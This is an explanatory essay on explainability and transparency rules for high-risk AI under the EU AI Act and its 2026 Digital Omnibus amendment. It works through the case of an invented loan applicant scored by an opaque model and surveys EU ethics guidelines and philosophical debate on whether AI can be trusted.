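# Explainability and transparency requirements for high-risk AI in European Union policy

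## What is a high-risk AI system, and why is its opacity a problem?

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to the "high-risk" category, which includes systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers, evaluate evidence for the police or assist judges. Companies and public bodies may sell and use these systems only under certain conditions. One is that the people who work with a system can interpret its output and use it properly. In some cases, the person they make a decision about can also obtain an explanation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the core of the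 high-risk rules.

According to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision or prediction. This makes it difficult to tell whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, for example in hiring or in a claim for public benefits.

Anna, an invented borrower, asks her bank for a consumer loan of 12,000 euros to replace a broken heating system. The bank uses a scoring model bought from a software company. A loan officer enters Anna's income, debts, payment history and other facts, the model returns a score that marks her as a poor risk, and the officer refuses the loan. The refusal letter contains no reasons.

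Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system under its authority in a professional capacity. Anna is an affected person. The Act doesn't define this term, but in practice it means a person about whom someone makes a decision with the help of an AI system.

### Written rules and learned models

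A bank can automate lending decisions without AI. A programmer might write the rule "refuse if monthly repayments would exceed 35 per cent of net income". The person who chose the 35 per cent limit can defend it, and the bank can tell Anna that her repayments would come to 41 per cent of her income.

To build a learned model, the developer instead collects records of past loans, each with the facts known on the application date and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The developer then picks a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs a training program that changes them step by step until the model's predictions closely fit the recorded outcomes. Nobody writes down why a parameter has its value, because the training program set it only to improve the fit.

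How hard the result is to read depends on the form. One of the simplest in lending is logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability of default, each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *w* is a weight learned in training. A person can read the weights. An extra missed payment adds the same amount to the sum in the exponent for every applicant.

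The model that scored Anna is an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies its own series of yes-or-no tests to the data (such as whether income is above a certain figure, or whether the oldest account is younger than a certain number of months) and produces a small number, and the model adds these numbers up. A missed payment may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another with a different income and credit history. No single parameter records how much a missed payment counted in Anna's case.

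The Act's definition of an AI system requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The 35 per cent rule would probably fall outside that definition, but not every hand-written system does. An annex that the European Union added in 2026, listing types of AI for the bodies that certify them, has separate headings for machine learning and for expert and knowledge-based systems, which people build by hand.

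### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why an outsider cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. One is secrecy. The software company keeps its model confidential so that competitors cannot copy it and applicants cannot tailor their applications to it. Another is lack of expertise. Even if the company gave Anna the complete code and every parameter, she probably would not understand them, and neither would the loan officer.

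The remaining source of opacity is the model's complexity. Even the company's own engineers, who have full access and the right training, cannot follow several hundred decision trees well enough to give a reason for Anna's score. They can recompute the score exactly, but they cannot explain it in a way that a person could keep in mind and challenge.

Each source of opacity has its own remedy. A duty to hand over documents reduces secrecy, and a duty to write clear instructions helps people without expertise, but neither addresses complexity. To address it, the provider must either choose an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, or add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. A post-hoc explanation accounts for the output but leaves the model as complicated as before.

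Anna's application may have failed because the bank's records attribute a stranger's default to her, or because her postcode correlated with ethnic origin in the training data. Anna cannot see either problem, and the loan officer sees only a number. A recital to the Omnibus lists lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI systems, along with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, and vulnerability to attack. Unlike the other risks on that list, opacity also makes the rest harder to find.

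Writers often use transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably. Transparency means that information about a system is available, including that the bank uses it, how the company built it, what it can do and how to read its output. Explainability means that someone can give a person understandable reasons for a particular output. Interpretability means that the model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation without further aids. The bank could be very open about its scoring system, down to the error rates, and still have no explanation to offer Anna. The Act does not settle the usage, since none of the three terms is among the seventy definitions in Article 3 of the amended text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out that text with the changes marked.

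### The Act's tiers of risk

The European Commission describes the Act as a pyramid with four levels. The top level contains practices that Article 5 bans, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons) and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Commission counts nine bans, but the article now has ten lettered points because it lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material separately.

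High-risk systems come next. Below them are systems with lighter transparency duties, which require that people be told they are dealing with a machine and that deepfakes be labelled. The Act leaves everything else unregulated, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own chapter, with rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

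Credit scoring is close to social scoring, which is one of the banned practices. The ban covers rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A score that a lender builds from payment history and uses for lending would ordinarily be permitted. A system labelled "high-risk" can be lawful, but the label does not certify that it is, because other laws, including data protection law, still apply.

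### Two routes into the high-risk category

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 6(2), the route that matters for Anna, classifies systems by their use. Annex III names eight areas and gives a closed list of uses within each. A system that falls within one of these areas but serves no listed use is not high-risk under Article 6(2). The Commission can amend the list, but only where the risk is at least equal to that of the uses already on it.

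| Area in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification of people; emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning outcomes |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting staff |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring creditworthiness; deciding eligibility for public benefits |
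| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing the outcome of an election |

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. In the chapter on Annex III, the Commission argues that human involvement, such as a loan officer's, cannot change a system's purpose and so has no effect on whether that purpose is on the Annex III list.

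### The exemption, and why profiling never qualifies

A listed use does not quite settle the matter. Under Article 6(3) a provider can take a system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
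- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as with software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work, such as supplying a benefits officer with the relevant legal provisions.

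Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document the assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to any authority that requests it. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The European Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights.

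An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise be exempt. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The rule fits the purpose of the exemption, which is meant for systems that help process a case without affecting the substance of the decision. A system that profiles someone produces a judgement about them, and lending and hiring decisions rest mostly on that judgement.

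In one of the Commission's examples, a firm uses software to detect departures from its earlier pattern of hiring decisions, which might qualify for the exemption. If the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions, the software's provider loses the exemption, even though the software is profiling recruiters and not job applicants. Sorting people by age, sex or height does not necessarily count as profiling, as long as the purpose is not to predict or conclude anything about them.

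Anna's score evaluates her economic situation and reliability, which is profiling, so the software company cannot use the exemption. It would not qualify even without the profiling rule. In the Commission's reading, assigning a score is more than a narrow procedural task, and producing a specific evaluation of a case is more than preparatory work.

### Where the draft guidelines draw the line in lending

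The Commission's draft includes an example almost identical to Anna's. A system is high-risk if it turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a numerical representation of creditworthiness to support a decision on a consumer credit or a mortgage. A system that only values collateral, such as the house behind a mortgage, is not high-risk, since it assesses an asset rather than a borrower. The Act itself also excludes tools that detect financial fraud. Software that sets the price of a loan is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

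The draft's distinction between essential and non-essential loans looks harder to defend. The European Commission treats credit scoring as high-risk only where it governs access to an "essential" private service, and it classes leisure and travel loans, margin trading and premium credit cards as non-essential. If Anna had wanted the 12,000 euros for a long journey, a system intended solely for travel loans could have scored her on the same data, with the same result, without being subject to the high-risk rules. The entry on credit scoring in Annex III contains no such limit; the Commission derives it from the heading of the area and from a recital. The gap may be small in practice, because a system intended for both kinds of loan counts as high-risk, and a provider that claims its system is only for non-essential loans has to demonstrate this to the authorities.

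The wording of the guidelines could still change. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but it did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted one.

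### Which documents bind

The European Commission says in the draft that even the final guidelines would not be binding, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidelines still matter in practice. Secure Privacy expects national market surveillance authorities to start from them, so a provider who classifies a system differently will need to document its reasons. Member States must also take Commission guidelines into account when they set penalties.

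The AI Act, the Omnibus and the GDPR are EU regulations, so they bind in full and apply directly in every Member State without a national law to implement them. Their numbered recitals give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. When the Court of Justice interprets a regulation, national courts must follow its interpretation.

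Technical standards occupy a middle position. They are voluntary, but once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following the standard is therefore the safest way to comply. Ethics guidelines, such as the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019, have no legal force. Anna could rely on a regulation in court and could cite Commission guidelines to support an argument, but she could not win a case just by showing that her bank had ignored the ethics guidelines.

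### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It mainly delayed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. The European Union justified the delay by the late arrival of standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that more than 110 businesses based in the EU had also lobbied for a two-year pause.

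It also changed some of the substance. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where the sector's own law, rather than the AI Act directly, will contain the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure, to the best of their ability, that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy; they need only take measures to support its development.

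The rules for general-purpose models and most of the duties to disclose and label AI stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation in Article 86 is also outside the postponed sections, so its starting date is a separate question.

For people in Anna's position, the treatment of existing systems may matter more than the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union has made clear that this exemption covers the type and model, so if the software company lawfully sells one copy of its scoring system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical copies to other banks afterwards with no new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age, but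 private banks have no such final date. Lenders refit their scoring models on newer loans from time to time, so how long Anna's bank can keep using the old one will depend on how large a refit must be to count as a significant change of design.

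## Why do European policy documents ask for explainable AI?

The high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed began as ethics guidelines. In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with members from universities, consumer and civil liberties organisations, and companies such as Airbus, Google and IBM. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019. A first draft had received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that accompanies them.

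### Four principles and seven requirements

The expert group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It bases the ethical part on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that organisations are open about their processes, state what a system can do and what it is for, and, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people they affect. People value autonomy, safety and fairness for their own sake, but the group defends explicability mainly on the grounds that it builds users' trust and that nobody can properly contest a decision without it.

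The group turned these principles into seven requirements. An AI system should support human agency and oversight, be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly and without discrimination, and benefit society and the environment. Someone must also be accountable for the system.

Transparency has three parts. Traceability means documenting the data and processes behind a decision, so that people can find out where it went wrong. Explainability covers the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as why an organisation uses the system in a particular area. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and how accurate it is.

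The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wants people to be able to demand a suitable explanation of how an AI system makes decisions when it has a significant impact on their lives. The explanation should be timely and suit the recipient's expertise, whether they are a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. For example, a bank customer could ask why the bank bought a scoring model as well as why the model rated her a poor risk.

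### When nobody can explain the model

The group concedes that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For these "black boxes" it proposes traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong judgement about whether a prisoner should get parole, for example, is far more serious than a wrong shopping recommendation.

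With these substitutes, the software company would keep a record of the model version and the data behind Anna's score, an auditor would test the model, and the bank would publish its error rates. Anna might learn that the model marks 4 of every 100 sound borrowers as poor risks, but not whether she is one of those 4.

The Guidelines can be read in two ways on what is required when a black-box model makes an important decision. They say that people should be able to demand a suitable explanation, but also that substitutes such as records and audits may be enough where the model cannot be explained, provided the system respects fundamental rights. On one reading, a "suitable explanation" covers only the decision-making process in general, so a bank would only have to describe how it scores applicants. The other reading is stricter. If the right to a remedy depends on individual reasons, a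 lender that cannot give them fails the fundamental rights condition, however good its records and audits are.

The group also expects trade-offs between explainability and accuracy, since improving one may reduce the other. The Guidelines contain no formula for balancing the two. The group says developers should acknowledge the trade-off, weigh the risks to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document their reasons. If they find no ethically acceptable balance, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

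Suppose the software company compares its ensemble with a logistic regression and finds that, of every 1,000 borrowers who would have repaid, the ensemble wrongly refuses 40 and the simpler model 44. With the simpler model, everyone the bank refuses could get reasons to check, and some would use them to get a wrong refusal reversed. The test figures don't include these reversals. Researchers dispute whether simpler models are usually less accurate, but even when they are, comparing error rates is not enough to decide which model to use.

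### The checklist of 2020

The Guidelines included a trial checklist for organisations that build or use AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020. Organisations answer its questions themselves, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

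One question on traceability begins, "Can you trace back which AI model or rules led to the decision(s)". Under communication, the group asks whether the organisation has told users about technical limitations and risks, such as error rates. Only two questions are about explainability. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users on whether they understand those decisions.

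Both questions concern users. The glossary defines a user as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, which includes the loan officer. A person affected by the system, such as an applicant for benefits, is a "subject", and so is Anna. In its introduction to the questions, the High-Level Expert Group on AI writes that organisations must, as far as possible, explain decisions to those affected so that they can contest them. Yet a bank that trained its loan officers well but told Anna nothing could still answer yes to both questions.

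The group also deleted a question that dealt directly with the complexity of models, and the final list contains no equivalent. In the 2019 trial version, the group had asked whether developers had looked for the simplest and most interpretable model possible for their application. The software company would have had to say why it needed several hundred decision trees.

### What the White Paper kept and dropped

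The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020) gave the first outline of a binding law. More than 350 organisations had by then tested the trial checklist, and the Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law in many economic sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence proposed six kinds of requirement for high-risk applications: training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and special rules for remote biometric identification. These covered much of the list drawn up by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Non-discrimination became a duty to train systems on sufficiently representative data, and transparency became duties to keep records and provide information. The Commission left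 privacy largely to existing data protection law. Societal and environmental well-being was not among the mandatory requirements.

The word "explainability" occurs once in the European Commission's White Paper on AI, in a passage about research. The Commission hopes there that combining neural networks with hand-written rules may make AI outcomes easier to explain. The proposed information duty covered a system's purpose, the conditions under which it works as intended and its expected accuracy. The Commission considered this information important especially for deployers, though it might also be relevant to authorities and affected people. Citizens would have a separate right to know that they were interacting with a machine, unless that was obvious.

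None of this would have given Anna reasons for being refused. The Commission came closest with an example of human oversight, in which an AI system may reject a credit card application as long as a human can review the decision afterwards. The White Paper does not suggest how the applicant could argue her case at that review without knowing why she was rejected.

The Commission gave no reason for leaving out individual explanations. But it wanted to limit changes in the law to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist", and explaining every output of a complex model may not have looked feasible in 2020. It also noted that the GDPR already required organisations to tell people about automated decision-making.

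### Parliament's resolution and the recitals of the Act

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament called on the Commission to propose a comprehensive framework of ethical principles and legal obligations for AI, including the software, algorithms and data behind it. The resolution passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). A draft regulation in the annex would have required high-risk technologies to be easily explainable, so that others could review their technical processes. Parliament thus brought explainability back, but in a form that would help inspectors more than people affected by AI decisions, such as borrowers.

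The recitals of the AI Act show the influence of all these documents. Recital 27 includes the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. Under its transparency principle, AI systems should allow appropriate traceability and explainability, people should be made aware that they are interacting with AI, deployers should be informed of a system's capabilities and limits, and affected persons should be informed about their rights. According to recital 59, suspects may be unable to exercise the right to a fair trial, the right of defence and the presumption of innocence if police AI systems are not sufficiently "transparent, explainable and documented". Under recital 72, deployers should understand how a high-risk system works and be able to judge its strengths and limits. Under recital 171, affected persons should in certain cases get an explanation clear and meaningful enough to help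 them exercise their rights.

European policy documents contain at least five arguments for explainable AI, and their drafters seldom distinguish between them. The documents mention suspects, banks and borrowers for different reasons.

### Contesting a decision

Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal to everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. The Guidelines link explicability to this article. A person who does not know why a bank or an authority decided against her cannot tell whether the decision violated her rights, and cannot prove it if she suspects that it did. A remedy she cannot use is not effective, so she must receive the reasons for the decision.

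These reasons have to reach Anna or her lawyer while she can still act on them, and they have to be specific. Suppose the bank's records attribute a stranger's default to her. She needs to see the entry, with the date, the amount and the name of the creditor. If she learned only that "payment history" counted against her, she would assume that the bank meant a late bill of her own. With the details, she could dispute the entry under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

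EU law forbids discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in access to services, but Anna could not establish it from the reasons for her own refusal, even if the bank admitted that her postcode had lowered her score. She would need to know how often the model refuses applicants of different origins who are otherwise alike, which requires data on thousands of other people that her own file would not contain.

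Article 47 also has limits, because it protects only rights that EU law guarantees, and these do not include a right to a loan. If the model used accurate data and did not discriminate but misjudged Anna, she may have no violation to take to court, and this argument would not entitle her to an explanation.

Legislators can also make a remedy effective by changing who has to prove what, without requiring more explanation. In the White Paper, the Commission asked whether the burden of proof in national liability rules should be adapted for damage caused by AI. If the bank had to prove that its model did not discriminate, Anna would need far less information to bring a case, and the bank would have a strong motive to understand the model.

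Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compare legal and technical ideas of transparency in *Get Your Act Together*. They attribute to Bayamlıoğlu the view that transparency and explainability are tools for contesting decisions effectively and should be judged by what they contribute to that aim. This view gives lawmakers a clear test but leaves out people who have nothing to contest.

### Dignity and autonomy

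Those people may still have a claim to an explanation. The expert group writes in the Guidelines that respect for human dignity means treating people as moral subjects, not merely as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored" and manipulated. On this view, it is wrong to have power over someone's life without accounting for how one uses it. Anna could object on these grounds even if her score were correct.

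The argument also applies to human decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Jongepier and Keymolen, who hold that people often have a legal or moral right to an explanation when others make choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand. If a loan officer would have owed Anna an explanation, the bank still owes her one when software makes the decision. Gyevnar and colleagues say the automated process "inherits" this duty from the human process it replaces. It follows that a loan officer who refuses people on a hunch also wrongs them.

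Dignity and autonomy require different things of the bank. To respect Anna's dignity, someone at the bank has to justify the refusal to her by naming the facts that counted and defending the decision to count them. She might accept that her debts are relevant but not that the age of her oldest account is. To respect her autonomy, the bank has to tell her what she can change. It might say that the application would have succeeded if she had 2,000 euros less in card debt. That would let her plan, but it would not justify the refusal.

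In both cases the explanation has to be true. If the bank gave Anna a plausible reason that had little to do with her score, it might satisfy her without answering her question. Post-hoc explanations carry this risk because, as Gyevnar and colleagues note, they may misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

The strength of the argument depends on how much power the decision-maker has. Anna can apply to another bank, but someone scored by the police or a benefits office cannot go to a competitor. The difference shrinks if most lenders buy the same model, because a refusal by one would then amount to a refusal by nearly all.

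### Catching errors

A loan officer who understands the model may notice when it has gone wrong, which is part of the reasoning behind recital 72 of the AI Act. For this purpose, the officer needs to see an explanation before the refusal goes out, but the applicant does not need to see it. The officer needs general information to know when to be suspicious, for instance that the model is unreliable for applicants with less than two years of credit history. The officer also needs details of the case to know what to check, for instance that a default recorded in March 2024 accounts for much of the score.

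Even so, the officer can catch only some errors, such as an income figure that contradicts a payslip. The stranger's default looks like any other, and only Anna knows that she never held the account. The postcode problem shows up only when an analyst at the bank or the software company compares many files. Each of these people could catch an error that the others would miss, but only if the information they get suits what they already know.

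The argument also assumes that people correct more of a machine's mistakes when they receive explanations. Experiments have not consistently confirmed this, and an explanation may make a wrong score more convincing. The expert group asks in its checklist whether organisations have procedures to stop users from relying too much on a system, but it places the question under human agency and does not connect it to explainability.

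### Assigning responsibility

Suppose the bank was wrong to refuse Anna, and the refusal cost her money. Several parties could be at fault. The creditor may have reported the default under the wrong name, or the bank may have failed to correct it after a complaint. The software company may have kept postcode as a model input without testing its effect. The bank may have ignored a warning in the instructions, or set the cut-off so high that it refused many creditworthy borrowers.

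In the White Paper, the Commission worries that if nobody can trace how a harmful decision was made, the people affected may lack the evidence to build a case in court and may end up with less protection than people harmed by older technologies. Even where a manufacturer is liable for a defective product regardless of fault, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

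Courts, auditors and supervisory authorities need records of which version of the model the bank used, what data the company trained it on, what tests the company ran, what the company told the bank, and who at the bank approved the cut-off. A list of the factors in Anna's score would not help much, because it would not show who chose those factors or who had known about the problem. Most of the information in the records is technical and some is confidential, and Anna might never read it even though it decides her case. The expert group considers that a system can be open to audit without the owner making its business model and intellectual property public.

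Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish accountability from trust. A trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output as correct, while an accountable one allows people to assign blame if the output is wrong. They add that the law may need a different conception of transparency for each aim.

A law could assign responsibility without any explanation by making the bank liable for every wrongful refusal, whatever the cause. Anna would then know whom to sue. But the bank would still need the records to recover its losses from the software company, and anyone who wanted to prevent the next mistake would need them too.

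### Trust and uptake

The Commission makes an economic argument throughout the White Paper. It wanted to attract more than 20 billion euros of investment in AI in the EU each year over the following decade, and it named lack of trust as a main factor holding back wider use. It argued that a clear regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses and so speed up the uptake of AI. Transparency would contribute to that trust by showing people that they have nothing to fear.

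This argument is aimed at the public and at companies deciding whether to buy AI, who need general assurance before anything goes wrong. Anna has already applied, and her refusal letter is private, so explaining her score to her would do little for other borrowers' confidence. Inspiring confidence requires little explanation. In the White Paper, the Commission considered a voluntary quality label for applications that are not high-risk, which would let users easily recognise trustworthy products without an explanation of any individual decision.

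Transparency may also fail to increase trust. If Anna's bank revealed that its model refuses twice as many creditworthy borrowers in some districts as in others, people in those districts would rightly trust it less. A government that cared only about uptake might prefer that they never found out. Transparency reliably serves the aim of building trust only when the system is good, or when the aim is well-placed trust rather than more trust. The High-Level Expert Group on AI comes closer to the aim of well-placed trust in a footnote to its checklist, which says that users' confidence depends on how well their expectations match a system's actual performance. Philosophers also dispute whether trust is the right attitude to a machine at all.

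### What a better letter could do

Suppose the bank sends Anna a new letter: "We refused your application mainly because of a default of 1,900 euros, reported by a furniture retailer in March 2024, and because your card debts are high for your income." That would be a good explanation for a learned model of this size. Anna sees at once that she never bought anything from the retailer, so she can have the entry corrected and apply again.

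However, the letter comes too late to help the officer. It contains nothing about how the model treats people from the applicant's district or who attached the default to her name. If the entry had been correct, she would have learned from the letter roughly what stood in her way, but not how far she would have to reduce her debts or why the bank gives a two-year-old default so much weight.

The bank could also send Anna refusal rates by district and ethnic origin, the model's version history, the test reports and the minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off. The one line that matters to her, about the furniture retailer, would then be easy to miss. The software company would object to disclosing its test reports, and some later applicants would arrange their finances to suit the model. Gyevnar and colleagues expect people judging explanations to use different measures for different audiences,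 such as intelligibility for people without expertise and objective correctness for providers. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

Project explAIn's British guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, distinguishes several types of explanation, including the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it and whether it was fair. It advises organisations to prioritise these types according to the domain, the use and the impact on the individual. For a consumer loan, the rationale and the data would probably come first, since the applicant can act on both. A supervisory authority investigating the bank would more likely begin with fairness and want figures for every applicant the model had scored.

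## What does "trustworthy AI" mean, and can a machine be trusted?

When Anna applied for her loan, she depended on the loan officer, the bank, the software company and the scoring model. She might say that she trusted all of them. Many philosophers would say that the word "trusted" applies to the officer, and perhaps to the bank, but not to the model. Some therefore reject the phrase "trustworthy AI", which EU policy has used since the 2019 Guidelines.

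### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to plan on its happening, even if one has doubts. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about the factor. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), proposed that it is the other person's goodwill. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because his habits had nothing to do with them. A customer who trusts a shopkeeper, however, expects him to wish her no harm, so he would betray her if he knowingly sold her poisoned food.

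As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could harm us through ill will or a lack of goodwill, without expecting them to. When we trust someone, we also give them some discretion over something we care about, as Anna did when she left her application with the bank.

Trust is an attitude toward a person or thing, and trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. One often occurs without the other, since people may trust a swindler or fail to trust someone honest. Trust is well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy, and justified if the evidence makes it rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" as the general term for both.

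Goodwill may be the wrong extra factor. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers care about them, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore replace goodwill with a moral commitment or an obligation. Others drop the extra factor and hold that to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Anna could trust a scoring model in that sense as easily as she trusts a lift. Critics reply that people care about the difference between reliability and trustworthiness, which this view misses. An employer who treats women on his staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy.

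### Metzinger and the missing red lines

The expert group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, without requiring goodwill. It applied the idea to the technology and to every person, organisation and process involved in a system's life cycle.

One of the group's 52 members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the concept in a newspaper article as soon as the Guidelines came out. In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He adds that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. For example, a lender could use a model that predicts very accurately which borrowers will accept bad terms.

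Metzinger also made a political charge. He called the story of trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry, "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers" (quoted in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*). This charge does not depend on the conceptual one, because industry could have invented a coherent concept for bad reasons.

His evidence was how the text was drafted. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*, based on interviews with members, that the group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed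 for the term to be removed. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and refers instead to tensions between principles that organisations should weigh and document.

Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies and three from lobbying associations, giving industry half the seats. Four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, confirmed that industry had played down the risks, and named the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope as a leading opponent of the red lines. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so the published account comes mostly from the side that lost. Klöver and Fanta also report that a section on long-term risks was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, so industry was not behind every deletion.

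Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies prolong ethical debate to postpone or prevent binding law. He still considered the Guidelines the best document in the world on the subject. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blog post by a researcher who had worked with him on draft passages, expresses the same disappointment and quotes his praise for the Guidelines' basis in European fundamental values.

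Later events partly supported the charge. The EU did adopt binding law, the AI Act, which bans a form of social scoring and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. But the Act does not cover military AI, and it lets the police use facial recognition under certain conditions. The charge of delay has held up better. The expert group broke off discussing legislation in November 2018 to finish the Guidelines, and under the Omnibus the main high-risk rules will start to apply more than eight years after the Guidelines appeared.

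### Why Ryan and Bryson would not trust a machine

Metzinger asserted, without arguing for it at length, that machines cannot be trustworthy. Ryan (2020) argues for this in *In AI We Trust*, where he lists five components of trust between people. One person is confident that another will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, is vulnerable if the other does not, could feel betrayed, and has a view of the other's motive. AI can satisfy the first three. Anna may be confident in the model, the model may be accurate, and a wrong score can hurt her.

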